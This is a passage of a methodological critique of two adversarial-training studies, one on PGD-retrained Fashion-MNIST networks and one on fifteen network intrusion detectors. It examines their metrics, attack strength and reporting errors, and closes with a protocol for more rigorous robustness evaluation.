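| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% | 0.388 | 0.758 | Scattered over the run |
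| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% | 0.440 | 0.198 | Many survive all 20 steps |

(The paper gives the two losses together, presumably in this order.)

Durgule concluded that loss and gradient similarity do not measure robustness, and that the number of steps to failure separates the networks most clearly.

### Why loss and gradient similarity did not rank the networks

Durgule contrasts the similar losses of the two retrained networks with their robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%, but the losses and accuracies were measured at different attack budgets. The losses come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so similar losses are to be expected.

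Durgule also recorded paths at 0.2 but did not present them. At that budget, the attack makes the network trained at 0.1 misclassify about 90% of the pictures it originally got right. Since a misclassified picture has a loss of at least 0.69, this network's average loss would be at least about 0.6, and probably much higher. Even 0.6 is higher than either loss in the table, so loss might have separated the networks clearly at 0.2.

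Average loss is a poor substitute for counting errors. If ten pictures each have a loss of 0.4, the network classifies all of them correctly. If nine have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 3.1, the average is also 0.4, but the network misclassifies one picture.

The conclusion about gradient similarity holds up better. Similarity measures how straight the attack's path is, not whether it leads to an error. In a linear two-class model, the gradient never changes direction, so the similarity is always 1, however easy the model is to fool. At the same budget of 0.1, the network with much lower similarity did slightly better under attack.

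That low similarity could also mean that the gradient turns sharply within one step, in which case PGD may follow poor directions and make the network look more robust than it is. Durgule suggests a harmless explanation, that training at a larger budget flattens the loss near each picture, so the attack wanders before it finds a consistent direction. A stronger attack would help to decide between the two explanations.

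### Does the number of steps to failure work better?

Durgule plots the steps to failure and describes the plot but gives no counts. It describes a scattered distribution for one network and a large group of survivors for the other, which is hard to reconcile with the accuracies. At a budget of 0.1, about 85% of the correctly classified pictures survive three restarts on the network trained at 0.1, and 89% on the one trained at 0.2. At least as many should survive a single run, so most pictures should survive on both networks. The description would fit a budget of 0.2 better. The plot might also leave out some survivors.

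The share of pictures that survive every step is the accuracy under that PGD run, so it is not independent evidence of robustness. Only the timing of the failures is new information, and it depends on the attack. For example, an attack with shorter steps usually needs more of them to cause an error.

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) had already counted PGD steps in this way to identify vulnerable training images and give them more weight. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) found that the 10,000 images most vulnerable to PGD were not the same as the 10,000 most vulnerable to the Carlini and Wagner attack. The size of the smallest change that fools a network is a better measure for comparing networks, because it does not depend on how an attack divides its path into steps.

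### Training and testing with nearly the same attack

Durgule used 20 PGD steps, a step size of a quarter of the budget and the cross-entropy loss in both training and testing. The test's main addition was the three restarts. The networks were therefore retrained against almost the same attack that was used to test them, and may resist it better than they resist other attacks.

Durgule found that the loss levelled off before the 20th step, so extra steps alone might not help much, but a different loss function or a targeted attack still could. Durgule leaves AutoAttack to future work.

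Results for other networks give a rough idea of how large the correction might be. Croce and Hein found that AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ImageNet network from a published 33.38% to 27.6%. The correction for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was three points. One-step training can leave a larger gap. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a WideResNet-28-10 had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

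A correction of this size would not change the ranking at a budget of 0.2, where the network trained at 0.2 leads by 5,989 pictures. At 0.1 the same network leads by only 228, so a stronger attack could reverse the ranking.

Another training run could also reverse it. Durgule trained with three seeds but gives only one value for each accuracy, with no measure of spread. Results such as "835/10000 correct" suggest the figures come from single networks. Durgule also chose checkpoints by clean validation accuracy, which may not select the most robust one.

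The study includes no other defence for comparison, although earlier work had proved strong results for the same dataset and budget:

| Network, Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, 2017 | 78.27% | 68.37% | 65.47% |
| Network trained with interval bounds | 84.12% | 80.58% | 77.67% |
| $\ell_\infty$-distance network with two ordinary layers | 87.91% | 80.89% | 79.23% |

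The first row comes from *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017). The others come from *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021), which replaces the usual weighted sums with distances, so that a small change to the input can change the output only slightly.

The last two networks have higher proven accuracy than Durgule's best network has under attack, so 75.26% is not close to the limit for this dataset. They are also much larger, so the comparison does not show which training method is better at equal size. The one trained with interval bounds needs 114 million multiplications per picture, compared with about 3.9 million for Durgule's.

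Durgule's results support the conclusions that training at a budget of 0.2 gave far more robustness at that budget than training at 0.1, and that a network can withstand PGD without steady gradients. The robust accuracies are upper bounds, which AutoAttack would probably lower.

### Fifteen intrusion detectors

In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) studied fifteen models that classify records of network traffic as normal or malicious. None is convolutional. Two are simple neural networks, and the others are decision trees, ensembles of trees, and linear or probabilistic models.

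Alatawi ran eight attacks on one of the neural networks, a feed-forward one, to alter malicious records so that it would label them normal. The attacks produced 820,903 adversarial records for training and 205,224 for testing. Alatawi tested all fifteen models on the adversarial test records, retrained them with the adversarial training records added, and tested them again. The average attack success rate fell from 0.56 to 0.25.

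The study's breadth and its separate results for each attack are useful. Alatawi also released the code and limited the conclusions to transferred examples. But the paper describes no attack generated anew against a retrained model, so the 0.25 comes from a static test set and cannot be used to estimate how well a new attack would work.

The source of the attacks matters even for the original models. Alatawi's figures imply that the adversarial records fooled the feed-forward network the attacks targeted about 82% of the time, but fooled LGBM, an ensemble of decision trees, only about 25% of the time. Undefended LGBM thus matched the average of the retrained models, perhaps only because the attacks targeted a very different model.

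Gradient attacks do not work directly on decision trees, but two of the eight attacks, ZOO and HopSkipJump, need no gradients. ZOO uses a model's output scores and HopSkipJump uses only its predicted labels, so Alatawi could have run both against every retrained model.

Gradient attacks are easy to run directly on neural networks. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, testing two neural detectors with FGSM and 40-step PGD at stated budgets of 0.01 to 0.1. They used transferred examples only for a random forest, which has no gradients. They did not adversarially retrain any model, but their attack design would suit a study that did.

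### The extra class

The original detectors chose between two classes, normal and attack. The retrained detectors added a third class, adversarial, for altered malicious records. In both cases, an attack succeeded only if the detector labelled the record normal.

The third class gives a detector a new way to pass the test, by learning to recognise traces of the attack software. Those traces seem strong, because another of Alatawi's models was 97% accurate at identifying which of the eight attacks had altered a record.

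The same author had reported these experiments in a doctoral thesis, *Evaluation and Detection of Adversarial Attacks in ML-based NIDS* (Alatwi, 2024, with the name spelled slightly differently). The thesis also covers such attacks on two other traffic datasets. Targeted PGD altered 93% and 85% of the features on average, and at least 98% of the altered records contained impossible values. A detector could learn to spot such records without becoming harder to fool with more careful changes.

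*Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that detectors may seem effective against fixed attacks but fail when the attacker's objective includes the detector's score. Here the attacker could aim for the normal label on the retrained model, which would lower the scores of both other classes.

The change of classes also makes other measures hard to compare. Alatawi combines balanced accuracy (the average recall over the classes), the macro-F1 score (which averages a combination of precision and recall over the classes) and the attack success rate into a Robustness Index:

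$$\text{RI} = \frac{\text{balanced accuracy} + \text{macro-F1} - \text{attack success rate} + 1}{3}.$$

The average index rose from 0.68 to 0.80, but its first two terms average over two classes before retraining and three afterwards. The retrained model's score falls when it confuses an ordinary attack with an adversarial one, an error the original model could not make. Alatawi could have avoided this by retraining with the original two classes and labelling altered records as attacks.

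### Where does the 44.46% come from?

Alatawi describes the fall from 0.56 to 0.25 as "a reduction of 44.46%". The relative reduction is actually

$$\frac{0.56 - 0.25}{0.56} \approx 55\%.$$

Rounding cannot explain the difference, since the unrounded averages would give a reduction of between 54% and 57%. The share of attack success that remains is 0.25/0.56, or about 44.6%, so Alatawi probably reported the share left instead of the share removed. Averaging each model's reduction could also give 44.46%. The paper and the thesis both give the percentage without a formula.

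The abstract contains another discrepancy, giving the starting average as 0.41. Alatawi's recall figures make it possible to check which is right. The detectors caught 87% of unaltered malicious records on average, and 67% when the test also included the altered ones. If $s$ is the attack success rate, then

$$\frac{230{,}879 \times 0.87 + 205{,}224 \times (1-s)}{436{,}103} = 0.67,$$

which gives $s \approx 0.56$. The 0.41 therefore does not match the detailed results.

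Some of that 0.56 may not be due to the attacks. The detectors already labelled 13% of unaltered malicious records as normal, and the success rate includes every altered record labelled normal, even if the detector had also missed the original.

The averages also hide large differences between attacks. After retraining, PGD succeeded only 5% of the time and FGSM 3%. But Alatwi reports that success rose from 0.41 to 0.44 for ZOO and from a median of 0.18 to 0.39 for a version of the Carlini and Wagner attack, so an attacker would choose one of these two.

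The same problem affects the study's best defence, an adversarially trained ensemble based on LGBM. The average attack success rate against it was 3%, but seven of the eight attacks never succeeded and the other, ZOO, succeeded 27% of the time.

Alatawi's results support the claim that retraining helped these detectors recognise stored examples from most of the eight attacks, but they do not show how well the detectors would perform against an attacker who adapts to the retraining.

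### A protocol for one small network

The following steps assume a network like Durgule's, ten classes and one graphics card.

1. Before training, write down the norm, the budget and what counts as a successful attack. For Fashion-MNIST, use an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, a larger one such as 0.2, and a few small ones at which the baseline still gets some pictures right.
2. Set aside 5,000 training pictures for validation. Train a baseline and a retrained network with the same architecture, data and classes, using three random seeds for each.
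3. Choose the retrained network's checkpoint by its accuracy on validation pictures under a fresh PGD attack. Choose the baseline's by clean accuracy.
4. Attack the baseline with PGD. If its accuracy at 0.1 is not close to zero, look for a fault in the attack before continuing.
5. Attack each retrained network using its own gradients and a longer attack than in training. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) trained a similar network with 20 PGD steps but tested it with 100 steps of 0.01. Add ten restarts, then double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling.
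6. Run the full AutoAttack on all 10,000 test pictures at the main budget. For a network this small, it needs at most about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ multiplications, which should take a modern graphics card less than an hour.
7. Test each retrained network on examples from the baseline and from a retrained network with another seed. Step 2 has already supplied both.
8. Check whether Square Attack or the transferred examples broke pictures that the gradient attacks missed. If they did, improve the gradient attack and repeat step 5. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) identified gradient masking in two defences with a similar check.
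9. At each budget, combine the results of all attacks picture by picture. Report clean and robust accuracy for each seed, with the mean and standard deviation. Calculate any percentage reduction from the unrounded counts, and give the formula.
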